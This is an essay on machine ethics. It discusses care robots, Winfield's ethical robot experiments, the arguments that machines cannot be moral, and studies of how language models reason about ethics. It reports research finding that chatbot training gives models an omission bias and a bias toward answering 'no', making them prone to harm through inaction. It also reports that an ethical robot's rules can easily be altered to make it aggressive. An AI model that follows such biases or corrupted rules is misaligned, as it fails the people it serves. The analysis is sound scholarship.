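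The device that traps the woman in this example, which is meant to count against moral machines, is an ordinary safety feature. It measures the alcohol in her breath and blocks the ignition, whatever is happening in the house. Formosa and Ryan ask whether this is better than a machine that could try to assess her situation. It might be, because such a machine would have to recognise domestic violence from inside a car, and any drunk driver could claim to be fleeing it. Adam Poulsen, who designs care robots, would leave the breathalyser as it is, because its purpose is safety and it could do harm whether or not it let her drive. A simpler answer would be an emergency override that starts the car and alerts the police, so that the woman could get away without the car having to assess her reasons for leaving.

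The fourth glass of wine is a harder case because nobody is in immediate danger. Formosa and Ryan ask what a relative would do. They say it depends partly on how drunk the woman is, but the relative should usually bring the wine, because people don't normally force one another to make the healthiest choice.

Poulsen and colleagues give different answers. The Andersons would have the robot follow the doctor's instructions. If she has told it to report heavy drinking, because that may be a sign of depression or interact with a medicine, the robot should contact her and refuse the wine. Poulsen would design the robot to always put wellbeing ahead of pleasure.

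Neely thinks that whether a robot should bring wine to someone whose health it could damage depends on the robot's purpose. A robot that serves as an extra pair of hands should bring the wine, just as a grabber for high shelves picks up whatever its owner points it at. A care robot should probably refuse, because a patient who agreed to have it has accepted some interference for the sake of her health. But patients also have a right to refuse treatment, and for a dying patient, the pleasure of the wine may matter more than the damage. Neely thinks these complications are a reason to give care robots the ability to reason about ethics.

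So people who all support research on ethical machines disagree about whether the robot should give the woman her wine. A neighbour's answer affects one household, but a company would install its answer in thousands of kitchens. That supports van Wynsberghe and Robbins's doubts about robots that decide for their users. But a simpler robot that always obeys, or always stops at three glasses, also follows somebody's answer, so it isn't neutral. Neely's point about consent seems the most useful here. A woman who asked her robot last month to stop her after three glasses is in a different position from one whose son changed the settings without telling her.

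### The robot and the hole

Most robots in this debate are imaginary, but Winfield and his colleagues built and tested his "ethical zombie". In *Towards an ethical robot* (2014), Winfield, Blum and Liu argue that people will trust robots only if the robots are "more than just safe". In their experiments, a robot called A had to stop a second robot, which stood in for a human, from falling into a hole.

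Winfield explained on Robohub that robot A's simulator, which he calls a consequence engine, tests about 30 possible next actions every half second. It blocks those it rates as bad, and the robot's ordinary controller chooses among the rest. When the rules also counted harm to the other robot as bad, robot A sometimes put itself at risk to prevent that harm.

The experimenters then added a second stand-in for a human, also heading for the hole, and ran this version many times. Winfield told Elektor Magazine that robot A sometimes saved one stand-in and sometimes the other. *On internal models, part 2* (Winfield, 2014) also describes a run in which the robot dithered so badly that it saved neither.

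Critics took this as support for safe design. Formosa and Ryan quote Miller, Wolf and Grodzinsky, who argued that making the robot more capable would have solved its problem, but making it more ethical would not. Formosa and Ryan answer that even a very capable robot will sometimes be unable to save everyone and have to choose whom to save.

Each side is right about some of the runs. When the robot dithered, it could have done better by picking either target and sticking with it, which is an engineering fix. If the two people in danger are alike in every way that matters, choosing at random is good enough. Moral reasoning becomes useful when they differ, for example if one is a child or one is much more likely to survive the fall.

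The experiments also make the difference between safe and ethical robots look small. Winfield points out on Robohub that the same engine can make a robot safer if "bad" means unsafe, or ethical if "bad" means something broader. "Bad" could also mean "not allowed" under a standard such as ISO 13482, which covers the safety of personal care robots. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins could reasonably say that Winfield had built a safe robot that accounts for more hazards.

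Winfield rejects this in his reply in Poulsen and colleagues. If you stop a child who is absorbed in her phone from walking into a hole in the pavement, you keep her safe, but your act is also moral because you intended to protect her. Robots have no intentions, he says, but their designers do, and an ethical robot puts those good intentions into effect. But the engineer who put a sensor in the lift door had good intentions too, so by this test the lift would be an ethical machine. Winfield needs to avoid that conclusion if he wants "ethical" to mean more than "safe".

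Engineers can check a robot with such simple rules, which is a great advantage. *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (2015) describes a model of this kind of robot and a test of it by model checking, which searches through the states a program can reach. The test confirmed that the model chooses actions that keep people from harm whenever it can. But the model only applies a ranking of individuals and then of outcomes, which somebody else has to supply. According to the paper, this is too simple for many situations in the home, especially those where privacy conflicts with a duty to report something. A robot that could handle such conflicts would need richer rules, which would probably be harder to check.

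Checking a program also doesn't protect it from someone who changes it later. In *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots*, Vanderelst and Winfield (2016) report three experiments in which they found it remarkably easy to make an ethical robot behave competitively or even aggressively. To protect someone, a robot has to predict what would harm her, and the same prediction can be used to harm her. Winfield adds in Poulsen and colleagues that the change was trivial because the robot's ethical rules took up very little of its program. Ordinary robots can be hacked too, but he considers ethical robots unusually vulnerable because corrupting their rules could be so dangerous.

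These experiments are the safe-design side's best evidence that adding ethics can create a new danger. They show that the reversal is possible in a laboratory, but not how often anyone would attempt it in a home. Some of the danger would exist without the ethics, because a robot that predicts people's movements to avoid them already has part of what it needs to run into them. Vanderelst and Winfield still support work on ethical robots, but they say that engineering alone cannot prevent misuse and that ethical robots will increase the risk without governance backed by law.

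### Three cases where safety runs out

Formosa and Ryan call the choice between safe and moral machines a false dichotomy. They say robots should be safe, but that safety doesn't determine what to do in three kinds of case. A robot may let harm happen by doing nothing, it may have to weigh one person's safety against another's, or safety may conflict with another value, such as a person's right to decide for herself. They add, though critics sometimes overlook this, that the robot needs moral reasoning only when handing the decision to a human would be impossible, too slow or otherwise unsuitable.

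Sison and Redín, business ethicists at the University of Navarra, reply to all three cases in *A neo-aristotelian perspective on the need for artificial moral agents (AMAs)* (2021). They reject moral machines but think van Wynsberghe and Robbins missed the deeper reasons to reject them.

**Harm through inaction.** A safe robot that would never push you into a river still won't pull you out if you fall in. Sison and Redín suggest that people could avoid standing between the robot and the river, but that doesn't help someone already in the water. They also suggest, more usefully, that engineers could build a separate robot for rescues. A fall alarm in an old man's flat already works like this, calling for help without any concept of his welfare.

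But special-purpose rescuers only cover emergencies that somebody foresaw. In Poulsen and colleagues, the Andersons give the example of a robot looking after a small child who is about to run in front of a speeding car. The robot might be right to push him over, even though this would hurt him a little. A designer who had thought of this case could write an exception to the rule against pushing children. Without the exception, the robot would follow the rule and let him run into the road.

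Some choices set one person's safety against another's. A self-driving car that cannot stop in time may have to hit either one person or several. A robotic triage nurse without enough medicine for everyone has to decide who gets it. Sison and Redín say that machines will face such choices only if people choose to let them decide alone. A law could forbid this, just as laws forbid minors from buying guns.

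This is a good answer for the triage nurse, provided the hospital has a human nurse to ask. It is less convincing for the car, because nobody can take over in the last half second before a crash. The law would have to keep driverless cars off ordinary roads. In 2021 Sison and Redín thought the pressure to introduce them was fading, because Uber and Lyft had sold their stakes in the technology and the transition seemed 30 years away. Four years later, Reiter and colleagues cited Waymo's driverless cars as machines that already make decisions about safety in real traffic. People could still keep such cars off ordinary roads, but they would now have to reverse the decision to allow them.

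Rosas suggests that lawmakers could decide in advance what a car should do in a crash, and engineers could then build cars that obey the law without reasoning about it. Formosa and Ryan give an example of a very simple moral agent, a car that counts the pedestrians in each lane and swerves towards the smaller group because this maximises happiness. A car that obeyed a law to "hit as few people as possible" would swerve in the same way. Formosa and Ryan are right that somebody has to make a moral choice and that safety alone doesn't supply it, but lawmakers could make that choice years before the crash.

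Safety can conflict with a patient's autonomy. The refused tablet is one example, and Fossa gives a harsher one in Poulsen and colleagues. He imagines a patient whose illness has left her very weak but has not affected her judgement. A robot feeds her and gives her water without hurting her. One day she decides to stop eating and let herself die, but the robot goes on feeding her. It has done nothing unsafe, but many people would say it has wronged her badly.

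A designer could give the patient a stop command that the robot always obeys. The robot would not need to reason about anything, but the designer would be thinking about more than safety. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins could accept that, because they insist that ethics also concerns rights and freedoms. So safety in the narrow sense is not enough, even if careful design might be. But a patient with dementia might use the stop command because she has forgotten that she is hungry, and then someone has to judge whether she means it. The robot can call a nurse if one is down the corridor, but the case for a robot that can weigh the refusal is much stronger when the patient lives alone and the nearest help is two hours away.

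Poulsen tries to combine the two approaches by letting a robot make moral decisions only where they don't interfere with built-in safety. He gives the example of a self-driving wheelchair (Poulsen and colleagues). If its user is impatient, the chair can let him steer and choose the speed to respect his independence. If he is about to hit someone, it locks the controls and takes over. Poulsen also mentions a study in which 102 participants found a care robot that adapts to its user's values acceptable and usable, though this doesn't show that such a robot would prevent harm.

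Poulsen's rule of putting safety first works well for the wheelchair, where other people could get hurt. It works less well for Fossa's patient if the designer counts feeding her as part of keeping her safe. The designer therefore still has to decide what counts as "safety", which may be the hardest moral question in a care home.

### The proposed moratorium

Van Wynsberghe and Robbins conclude that policymakers should stop companies from selling robots they claim can reason about ethics. This would protect users and everyone else from the products while letting researchers continue to study the subject. In their view, people who want moral machines now have to give better reasons for building them.

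Winfield agreed in 2019 that explicitly ethical robots were not inevitable, but he called the moratorium premature because nobody had begun to develop them commercially. Only a handful of laboratory prototypes existed. Vanderelst and Winfield (2017) knew of only two projects that had put even limited moral principles into real robots, their own group's and the Andersons'. If explicitly ethical robots ever became practical, Winfield wanted a public consultation, followed by stricter regulation than other robots face.

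Banning sales is also a drastic way to deal with a misleading word. If the danger is that buyers will think a "moral" robot loves them, regulators could forbid companies to advertise robots as moral. A moratorium would also stop people from buying a robot even when they understand what it is. That conflicts with van Wynsberghe and Robbins's own objection to robots that overrule their users for the users' own good. They could reply that many users of care robots are frail or confused and cannot protect themselves as an informed buyer would. That is a reason for strict rules in care homes, but a weaker reason to stop a healthy adult from buying a robot for her home.

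Sison and Redín's objection to moral machines would remain however much safety or advertising improved. Following Aristotle, they hold that a moral act must be voluntary, meaning it starts from the agent's own desires and knowledge. A machine gets its goals from outside, so they think it can never be a moral agent. But they allow people to use AI as a tool, even to help with moral decisions. By their argument, a company should not call EthEl a moral agent, but a care home might still use it to decide when to call the doctor.

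The wording of the moratorium matters more now that a robot can run on a large language model. Its maker may never mention ethics in its advertising, but the robot may still advise its owner against a fourth glass of wine and explain why. A moratorium on robots that claim to reason about ethics might not cover this robot, because its maker has made no such claim. If regulators counted what the robot says as a claim, they might have to ban almost any robot that can hold a conversation.

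## The case that no machine can be moral

Some philosophers think that a robot would not be making a moral judgement even if it refused to pour the fourth glass of wine and gave excellent reasons. They don't expect better software to change this, and they conclude that people should keep certain roles for themselves. They could mean that a machine can never be a full moral agent, one that people can fairly praise or blame, or they could be making the much stronger claim that a machine can never reliably do the right thing. Graff (2024), in *Moral sensitivity and the limits of artificial moral agents*, points out that critics such as Robert Sparrow and Carissa Véliz do not always make clear which they have in mind. The difference matters to someone who lives with a robot, because she may be safe with one that is not a full moral agent but not with one that often chooses badly.

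### Sparrow on moral authority

In *Why machines cannot be moral*, Sparrow (2021) imagines a man called Adam whose father is in a coma after a car accident. If Adam tells the doctors to stop treatment, his father will probably die and his organs could save three people. If they continue, his father will probably live for another ten years with a lower quality of life. Adam loves him and doesn't know what to do. He installs an app, trained on ethics journals and interviews with ethicists, that very accurately reproduces the advice a panel of experts would give. He follows its advice and sleeps well that night.

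Sparrow thinks Adam has been foolish, and compares him with Brian, who uses an app to work out the cost of a mortgage, and Charles, who lets a good mechanic decide how to fix his car. Neither seems shallow for taking advice without further thought, because it doesn't matter who does the sum or diagnoses the engine. But Adam's decision is his own, and he remains responsible for it whatever he consults. If he later believes he chose wrongly, he will feel remorse, however good the app was.

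Adam could still have asked a person. Sparrow thinks the most valuable advice comes from someone who has faced a similar choice, and that its weight depends on the adviser's life and on how seriously she speaks. He calls this moral authority, and it explains why the same sentiment can be profound from a wise person and banal on a tea towel. A machine has not lived a life that could show it understands what is at stake, and it lacks the expressive face and body that help people tell a serious adviser from a glib one. Sparrow says it can at most advise Adam the way a book can.

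Sparrow applies this to machines that act by themselves. A moral decision could be a machine's own only if it made sense to say that the machine felt remorse, or that guilt had blighted its life. He denies that this will make sense in the foreseeable future and struggles to imagine that it ever could.

The story is convincing about Adam, who hands over a decision that was his, but it doesn't show that a machine would decide badly when nobody else is there. Sparrow accepts that machines' choices can have better or worse consequences and show people more or less respect. His emphasis on faces also seems too strong, since readers find wisdom in the letters of people who died centuries ago. He could answer that those writers had lived and suffered, but then it is the life that matters, and a face is only the usual way of learning about it.

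He concludes that, in practice, people do all the ethics, whatever the machine appears to be doing. If a robot meets a situation that its designers and users could not anticipate, the designers, the users, or both become responsible for what it does. When the stakes are high enough, this may be a strong reason not to use the machine at all. That would obviously apply to ending life support, but not to reminding someone to take a vitamin.

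### Véliz and Torrance on feeling and consciousness

Sparrow's objection is that a machine lacks a life story, but Véliz's main objection, in *Moral zombies* (2021), is that it feels nothing. Philosophers of mind use "zombie" for an imaginary creature that behaves exactly like a person but has no experiences. Véliz imagines moral zombies, who give to charity and betray their friends as people do but never feel guilt or sympathy, and asks whether they could be moral agents.

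She argues that a moral agent must be able to act for moral reasons. To understand the reason not to hurt someone, an agent must have some idea of what being hurt is like, which requires sentience, the ability to feel pleasure and pain. There is not enough evidence that algorithms feel anything, so she concludes that they cannot act for moral reasons and are not moral agents.

Véliz gives the example of a robot that sees a woman struggling with her shopping and offers to carry it. A kind neighbour would do the same because he knows how sore arms feel. The robot has never had sore arms and doesn't want to relieve hers, so Véliz says it treats her difficulty as an instruction rather than a reason to help. She doesn't think people need to have felt the same pain to sympathise, since a man can sympathise with a woman in labour because he knows what pain is.

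Véliz holds that only a sentient being could identify ethical problems and respond adequately to them, so Moor's explicit and full ethical agents are the same thing. If she is right, no machine can be an explicit ethical agent unless it can feel. EthEl's list of numbers for harm and autonomy would then not amount to values.

The premise about understanding is the most questionable one. A robot could know that burns damage skin, that people scream when they are burned and that they will do almost anything to avoid it, and it could use this knowledge to keep a child away from the stove. Véliz would say the robot still doesn't understand why burning a child is bad. She may be right, but the robot would protect the child just as well without that understanding.

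Véliz also thinks that machines without feelings will make mistakes, because their instructions can only approximate moral reasons. If an engineer tried to stop a robot from causing suffering by telling it not to make people cry, the robot would refuse to help vaccinate a child. An exception for vaccines would fix this case but not the ones nobody foresaw, a problem Scheutz also raised about built-in precautions. This is a good objection to a robot with a short rulebook, but a weaker one to a language model, which has learned from many descriptions of crying children and can usually tell a vaccination from an assault. Véliz also wrote in 2021 that nobody can persuade an algorithm by giving it good reasons, but people now change chatbots' answers every day by arguing with them. She could reply that an argument is only another input, but her case would then depend on what the machine feels,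 because its behaviour is no longer so clearly different from a person's.

The philosopher Steve Torrance describes a related position, which he calls the organic view. On this view, a moral agent needs a kind of rationality that includes empathy, and empathy requires sentience. Sentience probably requires a living body that organises and maintains itself, so an android that runs on a conventional computer would lack sentience however intelligent it became. Torrance allowed that the organic view might be wrong but wanted machine ethicists to take it seriously. The view does not rule out all artificial moral agents, since engineers might one day build something that is alive.

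### The comparison with psychopaths

The philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh asked in *Virtual moral agency, virtual moral responsibility* (2009) whether people should regard artificial agents as moral agents and hold them responsible. He went on to argue that if morality depends on emotions, current robots cannot be moral, because they have no consciousness, mental states or feelings. Engineers could at most make them follow rules, and he thought such robots would be dangerous because they would resemble psychopaths.

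Brain injuries give some support to the argument that machines cannot be moral because they lack emotions. Nerantzi (2025), in *"All AIs are Psychopaths"?*, recounts the case of Elliot, a businessman whom the neuroscientist Antonio Damasio studied. After a brain tumour and surgery, Elliot was emotionally numb and could hardly make trivial decisions such as choosing a doctor's appointment. But a calendar program can choose appointments without feelings, so Elliot's case is weak evidence about what software cannot do.

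Psychopaths are a better test, because they reason well but lack much of the emotion. If emotion is necessary for telling right from wrong, they should be bad at it, and early research suggested that they were. Nerantzi reports that psychopaths did badly when the psychologist James Blair and his colleagues tested whether they could separate moral violations, such as hitting a child, from breaches of convention, such as talking in class. When asked why it was wrong to hit a child, some replied that it was not socially acceptable.

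Cima, Tonnaer and Hauser (2010), in *Psychopaths know right from wrong but don't care*, proposed another explanation. They gave moral dilemmas to psychopaths, to delinquents who were not psychopaths and to healthy people. In some dilemmas, achieving a greater good required harming someone through physical contact, and in others the harm was less direct. All three groups judged harm through physical contact less permissible, and the psychopaths' pattern of answers was the same as the other groups'. They concluded that psychopaths understand right and wrong but do not care about it.

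Later research mostly supports this, with some exceptions. Young, Koenigs and colleagues (2012) noted that studies of explicit moral judgement had not found consistent deficits in psychopaths, but in their own experiment psychopathic prisoners judged accidental harms more leniently than other prisoners did. Marshall, Watts and Lilienfeld (2016), in *Do Psychopathic Individuals Possess a Misaligned Moral Compass?*, combined 23 sets of results with 4,376 participants and found a small but statistically significant relation between psychopathy and abnormal moral judgement. A relation this small is hard to reconcile with the idea that psychopaths have no moral sense.

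Aharoni and colleagues also repeated Blair's task, but told participants that exactly half of the violations were moral. Psychopathy as a whole no longer predicted worse performance, though participants who scored high on its emotional traits, such as lack of empathy, still did worse. *Psychopaths and blame* suggests that psychopaths could use the proportion as a clue, which took only ordinary intelligence. If so, they may have been working out how other people use the word "moral" without seeing the difference for themselves. A language model could pass the test in the same way.

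The results also depend on the type of question asked. *High levels of psychopathic traits alters moral choice but not moral judgment* (2013) found that psychopathic traits were related to what people said they would do, but not to what they said was acceptable. *Impact of Psychopathy on Moral Judgments about Causing Fear and Physical Harm* (2015) argues that the usual dilemmas miss the real deficit because they test abstract principles. When its researchers asked separately about frightening people and physically hurting them, psychopathy impaired judgements about fear but had little effect on judgements about physical harm.

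So psychopaths seem to judge most cases as other people do, with gaps where the harm is someone's distress. This weakens the claim that a machine without emotions could not tell right from wrong, but it strengthens a different worry, that correct judgement does not restrain an agent with no concern for anyone. The gap over fear also matters for robots in care homes, because a robot might correctly classify dropping a patient as wrong and still fail to detect that she is terrified of being lifted.

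The comparison between robots and psychopaths has limits. Psychopaths are conscious and have desires of their own, and some of them cheat or threaten people to get money or excitement. A robot that reminds patients to take their medicine has no such motives. Nerantzi thinks psychopaths and AI agents are alike mainly in that both can calculate how to reach a goal without moral emotions to hold them back. Someone else supplies the machine's goal. A companion robot could therefore behave like a swindler if its maker rewards it for sales, but it might be harmless if given a different goal.

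Psychopaths also make it harder to say who deserves blame. Courts hold them criminally responsible even though they lack moral emotions. Nerantzi observes that anyone who excuses machines for lacking these emotions has a reason to excuse psychopaths too. Véliz partly agrees, since she thinks psychopaths are not full moral agents either. Their ability to feel is consistent with her view, because she claims only that sentience is necessary for moral agency, not sufficient. A court that punishes psychopaths but excuses machines would need to rely on some other difference, such as that psychopaths mind being in prison.

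### Who answers for what a robot does

Suppose a care robot has learned from thousands of households how to interpret a refusal of food. A patient confused by a new medicine refuses to eat. The robot treats her refusal as a real choice and does not call the nurse, and she dies. No engineer wrote the rule the robot followed, and the care home had bought a certified product. If people are responsible only for what they could foresee or control, and nobody could have foreseen or controlled this decision, then no person seems responsible for it. If Sparrow and Véliz are right, the robot cannot be blamed either.

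This is the responsibility gap, an idea that *The Testimony Gap* (Sparrow and colleagues, 2025) traces to a 2004 paper by Andreas Matthias and to Sparrow's own work on military robots. According to the paper, AI may stop people from assigning responsibility to anyone, or it may lead them to blame someone who had no control, such as the nurse on duty. Traditional accounts of responsibility usually describe a person whose action has direct and well-defined consequences (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Computing and Moral Responsibility*, 2012). In the care home, many people and a great deal of software come between any one action and the death.

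Véliz, like Formosa and Ryan, also worries that people will blame the robot when a human is at fault. She thinks this encourages designers and companies to be reckless. Punishing a robot would only be for show, because locking it in a cell takes away nothing it values. In her view, people are fully responsible for the tools they make and use. If she is right, there is no responsibility gap in the care home, even if some people would like there to be one.

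The owner of a robot is in some ways like the owner of a dog. A dog owner cannot predict everything her dog will do, and nobody thinks the dog is morally responsible when it bites the postman. But she chose to keep a dog, and she could have trained it or put it on a lead, so it is reasonable to make her pay. The law can do this without proof that she was careless, which lawyers call strict liability. Treating a robot's owner the same way is less fair, because she usually can't retrain the robot, and its manufacturer, unlike a dog breeder, can change its behaviour overnight with a software update. More of the responsibility should therefore go to the manufacturer.

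Insurance could also pay victims quickly, before anyone has established who was at fault. If accidents raise premiums, manufacturers have a reason to prevent accidents. Regulators could require each care home to name a person responsible for its robots. This only works if that person has the authority to switch them off, since otherwise she would be blamed for harm she couldn't prevent. Responsibility can also be shared among the people on Véliz's list, which includes those who design, program, commission, implement and audit a system. Each could answer for a part, but they might blame one another.

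These measures deal well with compensation and fairly well with carelessness, but they don't help much when everyone took reasonable care and the patient still died. Hospitals already have deaths like this, and people do not usually say that a careful surgeon has left a responsibility gap. But the surgeon can sit down with the family, explain her thinking and say she is sorry, and an insurer's payment does not replace that.

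### Judging machines by what they do

Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders reject the idea that moral agents need minds. On their account, an agent interacts with its surroundings, can change its own state without being told to, and can adapt its behavior. It is a moral agent if its actions can cause moral good or evil. They call this "mind-less morality". Their example is search-and-rescue dogs, which save lives although they are only playing a game and nobody could hold them morally responsible.

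As Véliz explains, Floridi and Sanders separate accountability from responsibility. An agent is accountable for a harm if it is the source of it, and responsible only if it also had the right intentional states. This lets people identify a harmful program and repair or delete it before deciding which human to blame. Véliz replies that calling something a moral agent already means people can praise or blame it. She adds that tornadoes act without human help too. The tornado is not a very good counterexample, because it doesn't adapt to the people in its path. Much of this disagreement is about words, since both sides think the program caused the harm and neither thinks it deserves punishment.

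Sullins's *When Is a Robot a Moral Agent?* proposes a stricter test. The robot must act with significant autonomy from its programmers and operators. Its behaviour must make sense only if people ascribe to it an intention to do good or harm. It must also behave as though it understands a responsibility to someone else. A robot nurse could pass if the best explanation of its conduct was that it believed it had a duty to its patients. Simon (2020), in *The Nonexistent Moral Agency of Robots*, objects that robots have no real intentions and no free will. Sullins's test doesn't require real intentions or free will, so Simon's objection is to the test itself.

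Coeckelbergh is also closer to this position than his comparison with psychopaths suggests. He thinks engineers might eventually build "quasi-moral" robots that learn to appear emotional and fully moral. He finds this less troubling than it sounds, because human morality relies on appearances too. People trust a doctor who seems concerned without checking whether she feels concern. But if a convincing appearance were enough, a successful swindler would be a moral person until someone caught him. Psychopaths are an especially poor example for Coeckelbergh's argument because many of them are charming and can fake empathy, as Nerantzi notes, which makes them hard to avoid.

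Coeckelbergh could answer that the swindler eventually fails to keep up the appearance. The philosopher John Danaher's ethical behaviourism relies on roughly the same idea. He argues that if a robot consistently behaves like a being that people already treat as having moral status, they should give the robot that status too, because behaviour is the only evidence they have about anyone. A review, *Sven Nyholm, Humans and Robots; Ethics, Agency and Anthropomorphism*, describes this as a claim about duties or rights that attach to the robots. The argument has to be extended to show that robots are moral agents, since a baby has moral status but no moral duties. Novelli, in *Psychopathic Killer Robots!*, takes a similar approach to consciousness. Nobody has direct evidence of any mind but their own, so he proposes treating an AI's behaviour as evidence of its mental states.

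Sparrow rejects the view of how we know other minds behind this argument. Following the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein, he holds that people normally see a friend's grief in her face rather than infer it from her behaviour, and usually have no reason to doubt it. He thinks the doubt never goes away with a machine, because more output cannot show that the earlier output was sincere. This seems too pessimistic about evidence in general, but there is a simpler reason to be careful with chatbots. A program trained on millions of human apologies would produce a moving apology whether or not it felt remorse. The same words from a friend are better evidence of remorse, because her body and brain are like the listener's.

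### Good conduct and answerable people

People who deny that machines can be moral must concede that a machine without feelings may still treat someone well. EthEl can respond sensibly when a patient refuses a heart tablet, without caring about her, and it will never lose its temper with her as a person might after a double shift. Véliz allows that an algorithm might get things right most of the time. Only testing, not an argument about consciousness, can show whether it does so often enough.

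Defenders of moral machines also have to concede that a machine can be unfit for some jobs even if it never makes a mistake, because answering for the decision is part of the work. If Adam's hospital had a program with a better record than its doctors in deciding when to end treatment, Adam might reasonably want its prediction of his father's chances. He might still refuse to let it make the decision, because he wants someone who can explain the choice to him, stand by it and regret it if it was wrong. A better record doesn't give the program any of these abilities.

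If this is right, machines can still do most tasks in a home or a hospital. When a robot carries a tray, nobody has to answer for a moral choice unless something goes wrong, and then the manufacturer or the hospital can answer for it. It is less clear whether machines can provide companionship, because some people want only conversation and others want to matter to someone. Putting a human in charge doesn't always help. If a doctor approves every recommendation from the program within seconds, Adam can complain to her, but she knows no more than he does about why his father's treatment ended.

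## How well current machines reason about ethics, and whether they act on it

Most of the philosophers in this debate formed their views before any machine could discuss a moral problem sensibly. Lazar, a philosopher at Johns Hopkins University, recalls in *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?* that until around mid-2022 he mostly thought machine ethics was a waste of time as a technical field, because the systems had no moral perception. He now thinks the leading language models are probably better at moral reasoning than the median human. He distinguishes knowing which act the reasons support from being disposed to do it. He says his own group has mostly studied the knowing, and most other researchers have done the same.

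### From Delphi to GPT-4o

Delphi was an early attempt to teach a language model everyday morality. It responded to a situation typed in by a user with a short verdict such as "it's bad". According to *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (2021), its training data consisted of 1.7 million judgements of ordinary situations that crowdworkers had made for earlier projects. The Andersons' MedEthEx learned from a single medical ethicist, and *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* points out that it could not have learned from two ethicists who disagreed.

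Delphi's data covered far more people and situations, but they mixed moral judgments with other kinds, such as medical and religious ones. *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021) points out that Delphi called it bad to drink soy milk if you are allergic to soy, and said you shouldn't drink coffee if you are Mormon. A household robot could use both verdicts, but a program that has learned which acts people disapprove of may not have learned why they disapprove.

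General-purpose chatbots can at least give reasons, and people like the reasons they give. In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (2024), Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues asked 299 US adults to rate moral evaluations without knowing who or what had written them. The raters preferred GPT-4's answers to those of university students. In a harder test, Danica Dillion and her colleagues compared GPT-4o's advice with that of Kwame Anthony Appiah, the philosopher who writes the New York Times column "The Ethicist". According to Scientific American, 900 people rated GPT-4o's advice as "more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct". The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds* adds that the test used 50 dilemmas and that raters saw no significant difference in nuance.

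These studies measure how good the advice seems, which may depend on how it is written. *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs* makes this objection to Aharoni's experiment, which used only ten pairs of answers. In *A moral Turing test*, which used older GPT-3.5 models, people agreed more with a justification when they thought a human had written it, regardless of who actually wrote it. The ratings are good evidence that people will accept a chatbot's moral advice, but much weaker evidence that the advice is good.

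### Biases in the models' verdicts

*Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compared how several models and a representative US sample of 285 people responded to 22 realistic dilemmas. Where self-interest conflicted with the common good, the models were more altruistic than the people. Where a moral rule conflicted with a better overall result, the models usually favoured doing nothing, a tendency psychologists call omission bias. People have this bias too, but it was stronger in the models.

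A second study, with 474 people, found the same bias and another one. Most of the models, but not the human participants, leaned towards answering "no", so asking the opposite question could reverse the models' advice. For example, a chatbot might answer no when a daughter asks whether she should tell the doctor how much her mother drinks, and also answer no if she asks whether she should keep it from the doctor. Both biases appeared again in a third study, which used everyday dilemmas adapted from the internet forum Reddit.

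Cheung and colleagues also looked for the cause of these biases by comparing a version of Llama 3.1 that had only learned to predict text with one trained further as a chatbot, according to PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*. The biases probably came from the chatbot training. If so, the training that makes a model a cautious assistant can also make it a worse adviser. A care robot with the same biases would be prone to causing harm through inaction, which Formosa and Ryan worry about.

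Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that models' verdicts were highly sensitive to changes as small as relabelling the options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)". They concluded that earlier claims about the models' moral judgements could not stand. The earlier tests could have overstated or understated how closely models agree with people.

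### Grading the reasoning

If reasonable people can disagree about a dilemma, it makes sense to grade the argument as well as the answer. For *MoReBench* (2025), 53 experts in moral philosophy wrote more than 23,000 criteria for grading responses to 1,000 dilemmas. In some dilemmas a person wants advice, and in others an AI agent has to decide for itself. Each criterion has a weight from −3 to +3. A model gains marks for doing something the experts consider important, such as recognising who would be affected, and loses marks for something harmful, such as recommending a crime. Another language model, GPT-oss-120b, marks the responses.

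The main results are for the "thinking" that a reasoning model writes before its answer, or for a summary where the company does not release the original. On average across the 14 models, the thinking satisfied 81.1% of the criteria about avoiding harmful advice but only 47.9% of those about weighing considerations against each other. (These averages come from the results listed for each model. The paper's text gives 77.5% and 41.5%.) On weighing considerations, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 26.9%, Claude Opus 4.1 43.3%, GPT-5 51.5% and the best model, Qwen3-235B, 65.1%.

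A score near 50% may not be a failure. Experts wrote careful arguments of about 500 words for opposite conclusions on 30 of the dilemmas, and these scored on average only 0.53 for one conclusion and 0.55 for the other. These overall scores weight the criteria, so they aren't directly comparable with the percentages above, but they suggest that good human reasoning also leaves out much of what other experts want to see. The near-identical scores also suggest that the criteria don't favour one side of a dilemma.

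Models have learned to avoid saying harmful things better than they have learned to explain why one consideration outweighs another. In one case, *MoReBench* found that Claude Opus 4.1 planned a balanced analysis of several ethical frameworks but didn't reach any particular solution. A robot has to reach one, because it must either pour the wine or leave it in the bottle.

The models also did better when told to reason like Kant or like the utilitarian Jeremy Bentham (65.9% and 64.8%) than like Aristotle (58.0%). This slightly supports Sullins's view that Aristotle's practical wisdom will be hardest for robots.

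### Reasoning or imitation

Chatbots are trained on many discussions of lying, loyalty and end-of-life care. A chatbot could therefore give a good answer either by working out what matters in the case or by drawing on answers to similar cases in its training data. Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2026), in *Discerning What Matters*, draw a comparison with arithmetic. A program that perfectly predicted how people answer maths questions would reproduce their mistakes, so it would not count as good at maths.

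They tried to tell the two explanations apart with two experiments. The first used 12 stories from published research. The models might have seen these stories in training, and the moral issue in each was obvious. Six models and a group of ordinary people identified which features of each story mattered, how much and why, then gave a verdict and listed any further information they needed. A separate panel of 590 people compared the answers in pairs. No model did significantly worse than the ordinary people on any of the five tasks, and GPT-4o did better on four.

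The second experiment used 12 unpublished stories, with morally loaded words removed and the important details left among irrelevant ones. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3 now did significantly worse than ordinary people at picking out the important details. GPT-4o, o1 and Llama 3.3 did about as well as people. Once a model had listed some features, its reasons and conclusions were no worse than a person's.

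The size of the drop is easier to judge as a probability. The experiment's statistical model gives each competitor a strength β, with ordinary people at zero, and the chance that a rater prefers the competitor's answer to theirs is

1 / (1 + e^−β).

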